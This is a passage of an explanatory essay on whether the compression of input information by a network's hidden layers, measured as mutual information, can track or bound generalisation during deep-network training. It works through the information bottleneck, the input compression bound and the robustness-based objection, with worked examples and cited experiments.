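# Whether mutual-information compression can measure how well a deep network generalises during training

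## Mutual information, compression, robustness and generalisation: the background

A deep neural network is a chain of numerical functions, called layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. A classifier is a network that assigns an input X, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. The correct class is the label Y. The hidden layers lie between the input and the predicted class, and the numbers they output are their activations. Because X varies at random from one example to the next, a hidden layer's activations are also a random variable, called the layer's representation, T. The encoder is the part of the network that turns X into T. Training adjusts the network's weights over many epochs, or passes through the training data, so the same input gives a different T as training goes on.

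The aim of training is for the network to generalise, meaning to do well on examples outside the training set. For about a decade, researchers have disagreed over whether the amount of information T keeps about X can be used during training to judge how well the network generalises.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the average uncertainty about the value of a random variable. If T takes discrete values t with probabilities p(t), its entropy in bits is

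H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely options has 3. The conditional entropy H(T|X) is the uncertainty about T that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = H(X) − H(X|T).

I(X;T) is zero exactly when X and T are independent. In a deterministic network the same input always gives the same T, so H(T|X) is zero, and for discrete activations I(X;T) equals H(T). *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) relies on this identity for networks whose hidden activations take only two values.

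Suppose there are eight equally likely inputs, numbered 1 to 8, of which 1 to 4 are cats and 5 to 8 are dogs. Then H(X) is 3 bits and H(Y) is 1 bit. An encoder that gives two inputs the same T has merged them, and different ways of merging give different amounts of information:

| Inputs that share a value of T | I(X;T), bits | I(T;Y), bits |
|---|---|---|
| None: eight separate values | 3 | 1 |
| 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 2 | 1 |
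| 1–4, 5–8 | 1 | 1 |
| Odd numbers, even numbers | 1 | 0 |
| 1–6, 7–8 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

In the last row, T has one value with probability 3/4 and another with probability 1/4, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. The group 7–8 contains only dogs, so there is no uncertainty about the label. The group 1–6 contains four cats and two dogs, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. This group occurs three quarters of the time, so the average uncertainty is 0.69 bits. Subtracting that from the label's entropy of 1 bit gives 0.31 bits of information about the label.

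Compression means a low or falling I(X;T). A network that moved from the first row of the table to the third during training would compress from 3 bits to 1 without losing any information about the label. The odd–even encoder is just as compressed but is useless for predicting the label. The information bottleneck, a framework from 1999, therefore makes I(X;T) as small as possible while keeping I(T;Y) at or above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1 bit, the cat–dog grouping is a solution. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) surveys the framework.

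It is a solution because of the data processing inequality. T depends on the label only by way of the input, and no processing of X can add information about Y that X did not already contain. Hence I(T;Y) can exceed neither I(X;Y) nor I(X;T). The same holds from layer to layer. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the representations of successive layers, then, as Geiger (2020) sets out in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*,

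I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ … and I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ …

Once a layer has merged a cat with a dog, no later layer can tell them apart.

Geiger also connects I(T;Y) with accuracy through Fano's inequality, which gives a lower bound on the information needed for a given accuracy. With ten equally likely classes, 95% accuracy requires T to carry at least about 2.87 bits about the label, out of a maximum of 3.32. High I(T;Y) does not guarantee high accuracy, because the later layers may be unable to use the information in T.

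Applying a one-to-one function to T, meaning one that can be exactly undone, changes neither I(X;T) nor I(T;Y). The cat–dog encoder could output 0 for cats and 1 for dogs, or 0.499 for cats and 0.501 for dogs, and both quantities would still be 1 bit.

### The generalisation gap and test accuracy

"Generalises well" can mean that a network has a small generalisation gap or that it has high test accuracy, and the two meanings can lead to opposite conclusions. Both start from a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. A network's risk is its expected loss over the distribution from which examples come, and its empirical risk is its average loss on the training set. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the generalisation gap as the difference between these two. Many authors instead state the gap as training accuracy minus test accuracy, where test accuracy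 is the share of unseen examples that the network classifies correctly.

Nobody can observe the true risk, and a test set only estimates it. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), treating this estimate as the true risk can hide noise in the test set, repeated use of the same test data, and differences between the test data and the data the network will receive later.

The gap and test accuracy can rank networks differently. In an invented example, an underfitted network gets 71% of the training examples and 70% of the test examples right, while an overfitted one gets 100% and 88%. The underfitted network has a much smaller gap, at 1 percentage point against 12, but much lower test accuracy. Almost anyone with photographs to sort would choose the overfitted one. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the extreme case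 of an untrained network, which has a small gap because it does about equally badly on training and test examples.

The two meanings agree when every network under comparison fits its training set perfectly, because the gap between training and test error then equals the test error. They can disagree when training accuracy varies, as it does a great deal over the epochs of a single run. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) followed a small vision transformer (a type of image classifier) as it trained on 10,000 synthetic pictures of cars and trucks. For roughly the first thousand batches of training examples, the test error was above 20% and the gap was small. After that, the test error kept falling, but the gap widened because the training error fell faster. The network was then generalising better as measured by test accuracy but worse as measured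 by the gap.

Studies of compression differ in what they mean by generalisation. *Bounding generalization error with input compression* (2022) uses training accuracy minus test accuracy as its target, while Nothnagel and Geiger correlate I(X;T) with accuracy on held-out data. Two such studies may therefore disagree only because they measure generalisation differently.

### Perturbation robustness

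Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, list robustness among the properties of a good representation, meaning that a little noise or a slight distortion of X should not change T much. Perturbation robustness means that the network's output should not change much either when the input changes slightly. The change may be random or adversarial, meaning that someone has searched for the small change that does the most harm.

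Robustness is different from accuracy on fresh examples. A fresh example is another draw from the same source, such as a photograph of a cat that the network has never processed. A perturbed example is an existing photograph altered slightly, often into an image that no camera would produce. A network can be highly accurate on fresh examples and have no robustness. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a standard network that correctly classifies 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, but has a robust accuracy of 0%. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly both unaltered and under every perturbation up to a size limit, here a change of at most 8 steps out of 255 in each colour value. Nobody can try every perturbation,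 so researchers run a battery of strong attacks, which gives an upper limit on the true figure.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) proves that, for a simple model of the data, limited training data can make adversarial examples unavoidable for any learning method, even when accuracy on ordinary inputs is high, so adversarial examples are not always the result of poor training.

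Stability without accuracy is easy to produce as well. A network that answers "cat" whatever the input never changes its output under perturbation. On ten equally common classes it also has a test accuracy of 10% and a generalisation gap close to zero. (Algorithmic robustness, which compares the loss on a test example with the loss on a training example from the same region of input space, is a separate notion despite the name.)

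### What "tracking generalisation" could mean

A claim that compression tracks generalisation could be any of three claims, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

Within-run tracking means that I(X;T) moves with the generalisation gap, or with test accuracy, over the epochs of one training run. A claim of such tracking must specify which of the two it concerns, because in the run that Carrell and colleagues recorded, a measure that followed test accuracy through the later batches would have indicated the wrong direction of change in the gap.

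Ranking means that, among finished networks, those with lower I(X;T) generalise better. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) scores candidate measures with Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on whether the measure and the generalisation gap put each pair of networks in the same order. The score is 1 if the orders match for every pair and −1 if they match for none. Suppose three networks have gaps of 3, 5 and 9 points and I(X;T) of 6, 8 and 7 bits. The orders match for two of the three pairs, so the score is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) measured around 500 networks only at the end of training, on the grounds that converged values allow comparison across architectures and datasets.

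I(X;T) bounds the generalisation gap if the gap never exceeds some function of I(X;T). The input compression bound, which grows exponentially with I(X;T), is one proposed bound. A bound can be valid but useless, as when it allows a gap of 140 percentage points, since the gap cannot exceed 100. A high bound does not show that a network generalises badly, and a bound on the gap alone does not determine test accuracy.

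Compression can correctly rank trained networks by their generalisation gap without tracking how the gap changes during training. In a hypothetical pair of runs, I(X;T) falls from 10 bits to 8 in the first while the gap grows from 0 to 9 points, and from 10 bits to 5 in the second while the gap grows from 0 to 4. The more compressed network ends with the smaller gap, as the ranking claim predicts. But the gap widened in both runs as I(X;T) fell, so it would be wrong to infer from the fall that the gap was closing. This pattern is plausible because nearly every network starts with a gap close to zero.

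### What a training-time diagnostic has to offer

A training-time diagnostic is a quantity that one can compute from the network and its training data during training, and that indicates how well the network generalises at the current epoch. The alternative is a validation set, a portion of the labelled data that the user keeps out of training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the usual procedure, early stopping, in which the user monitors the error on the validation set, stops training when it begins to rise, and keeps the weights that gave the lowest error. The final estimate of generalisation should come from a separate test set, because the validation data have already influenced the choice of stopping point.

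A held-out validation set is hard to improve on. If the true accuracy is 90%, a validation set of 1,000 examples will usually give an estimate within two percentage points of it, and each example needs only a single pass through the network. The method requires no theory of deep learning, and the user knows in advance that lower error is better. Its drawback is that it uses data that could otherwise be used for training. *Decoupled Descent* (2026) notes that a larger validation set makes the estimate more reliable but leaves less to train on. This can be a serious problem where labels are scarce, as in some medical work.

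So a diagnostic is useful mainly if it frees the held-out labels for training without a large loss of reliability. Methods with this aim already exist that don't use mutual information. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) uses statistics of the gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the weights, to judge when they reflect only the noise of a finite training set. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) stops training when a gradient-based measure peaks. It compares the resulting test accuracy with the accuracy from holding out 10% or 1% of the data, and reports that the measure matches or beats most of the alternatives. I(X;T) should be tested against held-out validation in the same way.

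Computing I(X;T), the mutual information with the input, requires no labels, which is an advantage for a measure of generalisation. The advantage is smaller if the estimate comes from held-out inputs, as in the experiments of Nothnagel and Geiger. The user must also know beforehand whether a fall in I(X;T) indicates better or worse generalisation. If it indicates better generalisation for some architectures and worse for others, only held-out data can show which case applies, so the user still needs a validation set.

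### Three views of compression

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe the compression view as part of the information bottleneck theory of deep learning. On this view, a network generalises because its hidden layers T discard information about the input X that is irrelevant to the label Y, so a fall in I(X;T) during training is a sign of generalisation. Amjad and Geiger argue that I(X;T) and I(T;Y) cannot measure generalisation during training, because generalisation is linked to robustness and both quantities can be identical for a robust network and a fragile one. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, hold that compression does bear on generalisation if it also counts how far the encoder depends on the training set. They propose to measure it by prequential regret, which is the number of extra bits needed to encode the training labels with successively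 retrained models instead of the final one.

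## The view that compression follows generalisation

The compression view began as a question about coding. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked how to find a short code for one signal that preserves as much information as possible about another, such as a code for photographs of faces that preserves the names of the people in them. This is the information bottleneck, with T as the code. In place of a threshold on I(T;Y), it can use a single objective, and the best encoder is then the one that minimises

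I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The positive number β sets how many bits about the input one bit about the label is worth. For the eight cats and dogs of the previous section, an encoder that gives all eight inputs the same T scores 0, the cat–dog encoder scores 1 − β, and the encoder that keeps all eight apart scores 3 − β. Discarding everything is best if β is below 1, and the cat–dog encoder is best if β is above 1. Keeping all eight apart is never best, because the two extra bits increase the first term without changing the second.

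### Why discarding detail should prevent overfitting

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, apply this objective to the layers of deep networks. They start by observing that most of an image's entropy is unrelated to its class. Ideally, T would be a minimal sufficient statistic, the coarsest grouping of the inputs that loses no information about the label. Exact ones exist only for special distributions, so the bottleneck objective allows an approximation.

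Coarse groupings help because training data are finite. Suppose the training set contains only photographs 1, 4, 5 and 8. If the encoder keeps all eight photographs apart, the training labels provide no information about photographs 2, 3, 6 and 7. If the encoder merges neighbours (1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8), the same four labels cover all eight photographs.

Tishby and Zaslavsky quantify the point with an earlier result on finite samples. If T has K possible values and there are |Y| classes, the error in estimating I(T;Y) from n examples is of order K|Y|/√n. This does not depend on the number of possible inputs, so the error can be small even when the input space is huge, as long as T has few possible values. They then replace K with 2^I(X;T), the effective number of values, and conclude: "Compression is thus necessary for generalization."

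"Necessary" is too strong if taken literally, because the result only sets an upper limit on the error. Tishby and Zaslavsky need compression to keep that limit acceptably low. They also saw no reason to expect the training algorithms of the time to reach the best possible trade-off, but two years later Tishby argued that ordinary training comes very close to it.

### The 2017 experiment

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, studied a task small enough for them to go through every possible input. Each input is a pattern of 12 binary digits, which stand for 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 patterns. The label is 0 or 1 and depends only on features of the pattern that stay the same when the sphere rotates. Rotations divide the patterns into 64 groups, and knowing a pattern's group is enough to predict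 its label as well as possible. A layer therefore needs at most 6 of the input's 12 bits. The labels are slightly random, so the input X carries about 0.99 bits of information about the label Y.

The networks had up to seven layers, with 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Their activation function, the hyperbolic tangent, kept each unit's output between −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained them with stochastic gradient descent, in which each update follows the gradient computed from a small random batch of examples. They used no explicit regularisation, meaning no added penalty or other device to keep the network simple. To estimate mutual information, they divided the output range into 30 equal intervals and recorded which interval each unit's output fell into for each of the 4,096 patterns. Researchers disagree about what such binned estimates measure.

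They trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, each on a different random 85% of the patterns, and plotted every layer in the information plane. The 50 networks followed very similar paths. I(T;Y) rose for the first few hundred epochs, which they call the fitting phase. Then came the compression phase, which took up most of the training. Over thousands of epochs, I(X;T) fell while I(T;Y) mostly kept rising. The layers ended very close to the curve of best possible trade-offs between the two quantities. A different task and architecture gave the same two phases.

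Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby believe that the compression is "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning. Their experiment supports this only indirectly. Compression and good performance occurred together, and the finite-sample argument gives a reason why compression might improve performance, but they did not test networks in which compression was prevented. They also computed I(T;Y) from the true rule over all 4,096 patterns, including those outside the training set, so it stands in for test performance rather than the generalisation gap.

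The most important result for using I(X;T) as a diagnostic came from networks trained on only 5% of the patterns. These networks also compressed, but they lost information about the label as they did. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby describe this as overfitting, attribute it largely to the compression phase, and suggest early stopping as a remedy. Somebody watching I(X;T) alone could not have told whether test performance was improving or worsening, because I(X;T) fell both when data were plentiful and performance improved and when data were scarce and performance worsened. The difference is compatible with the theory, since a network with few examples has little evidence about which details are irrelevant.

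### Gradient noise as the proposed cause

Nothing in the training procedure rewards a smaller I(X;T), so Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby look for the cause of its fall in the randomness of the batches. For each layer, they compared the average gradient with its variation from batch to batch. For about the first 350 epochs, the average was much larger than the variation, and the weights drifted steadily towards lower training error. Once the training error was small, the average fell far below the variation, and the weights moved almost at random. This change from drift to diffusion came at about the same epoch as the change from fitting to compression.

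Diffusion is supposed to cause compression because the weights can vary randomly only in ways that keep the training error low. Randomness therefore builds up mainly in weights that do not affect the predictions, and it obscures the input details that those weights carry. This raises H(X|T) as far as the training error allows while H(X) stays the same, so I(X;T) falls.

At any one epoch the weights are fixed numbers, so T is still a deterministic function of X, even if the training that produced the weights was random. Shwartz-Ziv (2021), the same person as Schwartz-Ziv, deals with this problem in the doctoral thesis *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* by treating the random part of the weights as a source of Gaussian noise independent of the signal. This treatment is justified in the limit of very wide layers.

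The thesis also adds experiments on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, in which changing the batch size moved the start of diffusion and the start of compression together. This is decent evidence that the two are connected, but not that compression improves generalisation. For ResNet-32, a larger image classifier, Shwartz-Ziv estimated only an upper bound on I(X;T). The bound fell during diffusion, but that can happen without I(X;T) itself falling.

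### Later evidence for the two phases

In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) deny that, in general, training has the two phases, compression causes generalisation, or gradient noise causes compression. Their best-known counterexample, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe it, is a network with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. It performed about as well as the hyperbolic tangent network but had no compression phase.

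Later evidence for the compression view is mixed. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites work by Gabrié and colleagues in which ReLU networks did compress when the input contained both relevant and irrelevant information, and an analysis of VGG16, a standard image classifier, that found both phases on CIFAR-10. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) accepts that ReLU networks can generalise without compressing in the usual sense. It reformulates the theory around synergy, the extra predictive power that inputs have together rather than individually, and reports clear compression phases where the standard version has none. This result supports a compression phase under the new formulation, but not the claim about I(X;T).

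In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo2 7B, an open large language model with seven billion parameters, through its initial training on text. Here Y is the text that follows, and for most of the results X is a single token (a word or piece of a word). At first, I(X;T) and I(T;Y) both increased. Then I(X;T) slowly fell, and the model approached the line I(T;Y) = I(X;T), where all the information T keeps about the input is also information about the text that follows. Smaller models had trouble compressing late in training. Across six families of models, the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T) correlated with performance on six benchmarks.

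That ranks trained models by how well they perform, which has no direct bearing on the generalisation gap. A model can also raise the ratio without any compression, by gaining information about Y.

### Deriving the input compression bound

The compression view has an argument about the generalisation gap, called the input compression bound. Tishby presented it in a 2017 lecture, and Shwartz-Ziv's thesis contains a proof. The bound comes from counting how many different classifiers a network could produce from a compressed representation.

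Consider first a single classifier that somebody has chosen before looking at the training data. Its training error is an average over n independent examples, so it should be close to the true error. Hoeffding's inequality makes this precise: the probability that the two differ by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). If training instead selects one of M classifiers, the probability that at least one of the M is off by ε or more is at most M times as large. Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

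gap ≤ √((ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2n).

So far this is a standard theorem. It is useless for photographs, however, if M counts every way of dividing all possible images into two classes, because ln M is then proportional to the number of possible images.

The next step replaces all possible inputs with typical ones. A long sequence from a well-behaved random source almost always belongs to a set of about 2^H(X) typical sequences, all roughly equally probable. The derivation treats an image as such a sequence and ignores atypical images. This is heuristic for real data, because Shwartz-Ziv's theorem assumes that each component of the input depends directly on only a limited set of others, and the result holds only as the number of components grows without limit.

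The encoder then sorts the typical inputs into cells, where all the inputs in a cell have the same T. Someone who knows T is still uncertain about X by H(X|T) bits, so an average cell holds about 2^H(X|T) inputs. The number of cells is therefore about

2^H(X) / 2^H(X|T) = 2^I(X;T).

The formula is exact for the cat–dog encoder, where 1 bit gives two cells, but it is a heuristic in general because it relies on the cells being equally probable. If one cell has a probability of one half and 1,024 equally probable cells share the other half, I(X;T) is 6 bits and the formula gives 64 cells, although there are 1,025.

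Finally, a classifier that receives only T must give every input in a cell the same label. With two classes and 2^I(X;T) cells, there are 2^(2^I(X;T)) ways to assign the labels, and the natural logarithm of this number is about 0.69 × 2^I(X;T). The published bound drops the factor of 0.69, which errs on the safe side. In the form given in *Bounding generalization error with input compression*, it is

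gap < √((2^I(X;T) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

with I(X;T) in bits. The thesis has ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), which makes almost no difference.

With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the term ln(1/δ) is about 3. At 10 bits the bound is √(1,027/100,000), or about 0.10, so the gap should be under about 10 percentage points. At 14 bits the bound is √(16,387/100,000), or about 0.40. At 16.6 bits it reaches 1 and no longer excludes any gap. Removing one bit from T lowers the bound about as much as doubling the training set would, which is why holders of this view value compression so highly.

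Counting labellings in this way also assumes that the cells are fixed before training, but a real network learns its encoder from the same data. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) raises this objection. Shwartz-Ziv concedes that learning the encoder this way could cause considerable overfitting, and that the count may be missing an exponential factor because so many encoders share the same I(X;T). The reply in both cases is that stochastic gradient descent keeps the network away from the bad encoders. That may be true, but the proof doesn't show it, so the formula is best treated as a conjecture about real networks that experiments have to test.

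### Testing the bound on infinitely wide networks

In a paper released in 2022 and published in 2023, Angus Galloway, Anna Golubeva and colleagues reported what they believe to be the first such test. They used infinite ensembles of infinitely wide networks because mutual information is tractable for them. In an ordinary deterministic network with continuous activations, I(X;T) is typically either infinite or a constant that training does not affect. In an ensemble, networks with different random starting weights give different outputs for the same input. As the layers become infinitely wide, these outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, and researchers can calculate its mean and variance exactly at any point in training.

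Here T is the output of the final layer. To estimate I(X;T), Galloway and colleagues compared how probable each output was given its own input with how probable it was across the training inputs. This gives an upper and a lower estimate. The lower one cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of training examples, so they discarded every case in which the upper one did. The least compressed networks therefore dropped out of the study. (It also follows from the formula that no bound in the remaining cases could be much above 71 percentage points.)

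The experiments used five image collections, split into tasks with two classes each. The first experiment sampled 900 networks per collection, each with one to five layers, one of two kinds of activation function, one of five regularisation strengths, and a training set of 250 to 2,000 examples. It evaluated each network at five points in training, which left about 19,000 usable measurements. The second experiment covered all 45 pairs of classes in each collection and evaluated networks only at the end of training. With δ = 0.05, the bound should hold at least 95% of the time.

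| Image collection | Bound held during training, % | Bound held at end of training, % |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 100 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 100 | 100 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 93.6 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 59.3 | 68.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 44.5 | 27.0 |

The perfect scores are weak evidence for the formula, because almost any bound as large as the ones it gave would have held. In the second experiment, the average gap was about 1 percentage point on MNIST and FashionMNIST, while the bounds quoted for the best networks were 12 and 8 points. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where gaps were larger, the formula failed far too often to count as a 95% bound. Its success rate also depended heavily on the activation function. On SVHN, the bound held for 52.8% of ReLU networks but only 0.3% of networks with the other activation function, a smooth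 curve similar to the hyperbolic tangent.

Galloway and colleagues point out that the bound holds much more often for accurate networks. It held in 94% of cases for SVHN networks with a test accuracy of at least 80%, and in 96% of cases for CIFAR-10 networks with at least 87%. But they chose these thresholds partly to bring the rate close to 95%, and a user without held-out data could not apply them. Selecting networks with perfect training accuracy needs no test data. In the first experiment, this raised the rate to 100% on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where it was 72.6%, though only 20 SVHN networks qualified.

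Where the bound holds, it can be close to the actual generalisation gap. One of the most accurate CIFAR-10 networks, with 1,966 training examples, had a gap of 5.6 points and a bound of 7.6. This is a real achievement, because bounds for deep networks are often too loose to rule out any possible gap. The bound was much looser for the corresponding EuroSAT network, at 25.6 points, although that network did slightly better on the test data than on the training data.

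In a EuroSAT experiment with 500 training examples, the bound rose during training, which fits poorly with the 2017 account. It began below 7 points, when the networks were guessing at random and the gap was zero. With n and δ fixed, the bound can rise only if I(X;T) does. There was no long compression phase. These results support the idea that less input information permits a smaller gap, but not the idea that information falls as a network learns to generalise.

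### Random labels and perturbed images

If one replaces the training labels with random ones, a network can only memorise them, and its test accuracy is no better than chance. A useful measure should register the difference. Galloway and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 EuroSAT images with natural and with random labels:

| Regularisation | Labels | I(X;T), lower estimate, bits | Training accuracy, % | Gap, points |
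|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.001) | Natural | 8.3 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Weak (0.001) | Random | 9.2 | 100 | 50.0 |
| Strong (0.1) | Natural | 7.0 | 97.9 | −0.8 |
| Strong (0.1) | Random | 5.3 | 71.3 | 21.3 |

With weak regularisation both networks fitted their labels perfectly, and the one that had memorised random labels kept about 0.9 bits more. The bound based on these estimates rose from 40.5 to 54.1 points. The theory predicts a rise, but this one is small next to the twentyfold difference in the generalisation gap. With strong regularisation the network with random labels was more compressed, yet still had a much larger gap. It was more compressed because it had fitted only part of its training set, which takes less information. I(X;T) is therefore informative about memorisation only when the networks being compared have the same training accuracy.

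The bound failed most often on the EuroSAT tasks where networks trained on natural labels were hardest to tell apart from those trained on random labels by their training accuracy. A user could run this check on the training set alone, as a warning that the bound may be unreliable for a task.

How well the bound ranks networks depends on what varies between them. Among networks that had all reached perfect training accuracy, those with a higher bound tended to have a larger gap, with Kendall scores between 0.19 and 0.39 across the five collections. A score of 0.39 means that the bound put about 70% of pairs in the right order. When training accuracy varied within a single task, it was usually a better predictor than the bound. On CIFAR-10 tasks, training accuracy scored 0.85 on average, against 0.75 for the bound, and it requires no extra computation.

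Galloway and colleagues also measured the gap on perturbed test images. In the EuroSAT example, they increased the strength of regularisation from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 1.0. The bound at the end of training fell from 50 to 23 to 15 points, and the gap on images with added random noise fell from 38 to 19 to 10. The poor robustness at the weakest setting would not have been apparent from ordinary test images. However, only regularisation and training time varied in this example, so regularisation may have lowered both the bound and the gap.

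Across the broader set of networks with perfect training accuracy, the link was weaker. For random noise, the Kendall scores ranged from 0.20 on CIFAR-10 to 0.42 on FashionMNIST. For a simple adversarial attack, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, they ranged from 0.12 to 0.41. SVHN had too few networks for a reliable figure. Galloway and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to networks of ordinary width, because infinitely wide networks approximate them less well as depth, regularisation and the number of training examples increase.

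## The argument that robustness rules mutual information out

In 2018 Amjad and Geiger raised an objection that, if sound, would make experiments on I(X;T) and generalisation largely pointless. They show that a robust network and a fragile one can have the same mutual information. Then, citing "the link between robustness and generalization", they infer that nobody can use the bottleneck objective, I(X;T) − β I(T;Y), to quantify generalisation during training. The inference takes up a single sentence, which they soften with the word "suggests". Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

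1. Generalisation depends on robustness.
2. Robustness depends on distances and on the position of the decision boundaries, where the predicted class changes.
3. One-to-one maps of T leave mutual information unchanged but can alter those distances and boundaries.
4. Therefore networks with equal mutual information can differ in robustness, and hence in generalisation.

For the first premise they cite, among others, Xu and Mannor's *Robustness and Generalization* (2010). Geiger and Amjad come close to treating robustness and generalisation as one property in the slides for a talk, *How (Not) To Train Your DNN Using The Information Bottleneck Functional*. Their list of what a good representation needs includes robustness to small noise, with "generalization" in brackets after it. Much of the argument depends on whether they are right to equate the two.

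### Xu and Mannor's theorem

Here an example is an input together with its label. Xu and Mannor divide the set of all possible examples into K cells, without looking at the training set S. A learning algorithm is (K, ε(S))-robust if the trained model's loss on a training example differs by at most ε(S) from its loss on any other possible example in the same cell. Suppose the n training examples are independent draws and the loss always lies between 0 and M. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

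gap ≤ ε(S) + M√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n),

where the gap is in loss. The first term covers variation of the loss inside a cell. The second covers bad luck in sampling, when the training set contains too many examples from some cells and too few from others.

The proof deals with the two terms in turn. Let pᵢ be the probability of cell i and qᵢ the fraction of the training examples that fall in it. If every qᵢ equalled pᵢ, the training loss and the expected loss would give each cell the same weight. They could then differ only inside the cells, by at most ε(S). In practice the fractions are a little off, and this adds an error of at most M times Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|. To limit the sum, Xu and Mannor use the Bretagnolle–Huber–Carol inequality:

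P(Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ| ≥ λ) ≤ 2^K exp(−nλ²/2).

The factor 2^K is the number of possible groups of cells, any of which might be over-represented. The input compression bound uses the same kind of counting, but with labellings instead of groups of cells. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for λ gives the square root in the theorem.

With 50,000 training examples, M = 1, δ = 0.05 and no variation inside the cells, 100 cells give a bound of 5.4 percentage points on the generalisation gap. With 10,000 cells the bound is 53 points, and beyond about 36,000 cells it exceeds 100 points, so it doesn't exclude any possible gap.

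The theorem concerns only the gap between training and test loss. Even a network that labels every cat and dog "cat" is perfectly robust in this sense, with one cell per class, because its loss is constant within each class.

### Where distances come in

The definition of algorithmic robustness allows cells of any shape and does not involve distance. Distance becomes relevant when someone has to find suitable cells for a particular network, because the obvious choice is to group nearby inputs.

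Xu and Mannor's first example is a classifier with a margin γ, meaning that no input closer than γ to a training input gets a different prediction. Suppose we divide the input space into regions small enough that any two inputs in a region are within γ of each other, then split each region into cells by label. A training example and any other example in its cell have the same label and the same prediction, so ε(S) is zero. With two classes, K is twice the number of regions. A more general result covers any model whose loss changes by at most ε when a training example moves by up to γ. Perturbation robustness around the training examples therefore implies algorithmic robustness. The step from the argument's first premise to its second depends on this implication.

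For feed-forward networks, Xu and Mannor derive ε from the weights. If the absolute weights into each unit sum to at most α, and the activation function's output changes by at most β times the change in its input, then d layers can magnify a small change by at most (αβ)^d. This bound doesn't depend on the number of units per layer. For ReLU activations β is 1, so a five-layer network with α = 2 can magnify a change by up to 32 times, and the cells have to be correspondingly small.

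The bound is useless for MNIST because there are too many cells. Each image has 784 pixels, so even dividing each pixel's brightness range in half produces 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶, for only 60,000 training images. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, made the bound much less sensitive to the number of cells, K. Their version depends on K only through its logarithm, and mainly on how many cells contain at least one training example. This can be an enormous improvement, but it isn't enough here. With a maximum loss of 1 and δ = 0.05, their bound falls below 1 only if all 60,000 images occupy at most 11 cells, and separating the ten digits already requires ten cells.

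So for images, the proven link between robustness to small perturbations and the generalisation gap gives no guarantee in practice. The first premise may still be true of trained networks, but only experiments can support it there.

Because the cells can have any shape, defenders of compression have another reply, which I think is more damaging than the looseness of the bound.

If an encoder is fixed in advance and its T has a limited number of values, we can group examples into cells that share the same T and the same label. The later layers cannot treat examples in the same cell differently, so ε(S) is zero however far apart the inputs are. K is the number of values of T times the number of classes. Xu and Mannor's example of majority voting, which gives every input in a region the most common training label there, works this way.

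With two classes and I(X;T) of 10 bits, there are about 2 × 1,024 cells if the values of T are equally probable. For 50,000 training examples, Xu and Mannor's theorem then limits the generalisation gap to 24 percentage points, while the input compression bound limits it to 10. Both limits grow exponentially with I(X;T). On this reading, the first premise supports the compression view, because merging inputs makes a network more robust in Xu and Mannor's sense.

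The reply has the same main weakness as the input compression bound, because the theorem requires cells that do not depend on the training data, and a real network learns its encoder from that data. But the reply does show that the argument uses "robustness" in two senses. The first premise refers to algorithmic robustness, which need not involve distance, and the second refers to perturbation robustness, which does.

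### What mutual information leaves out

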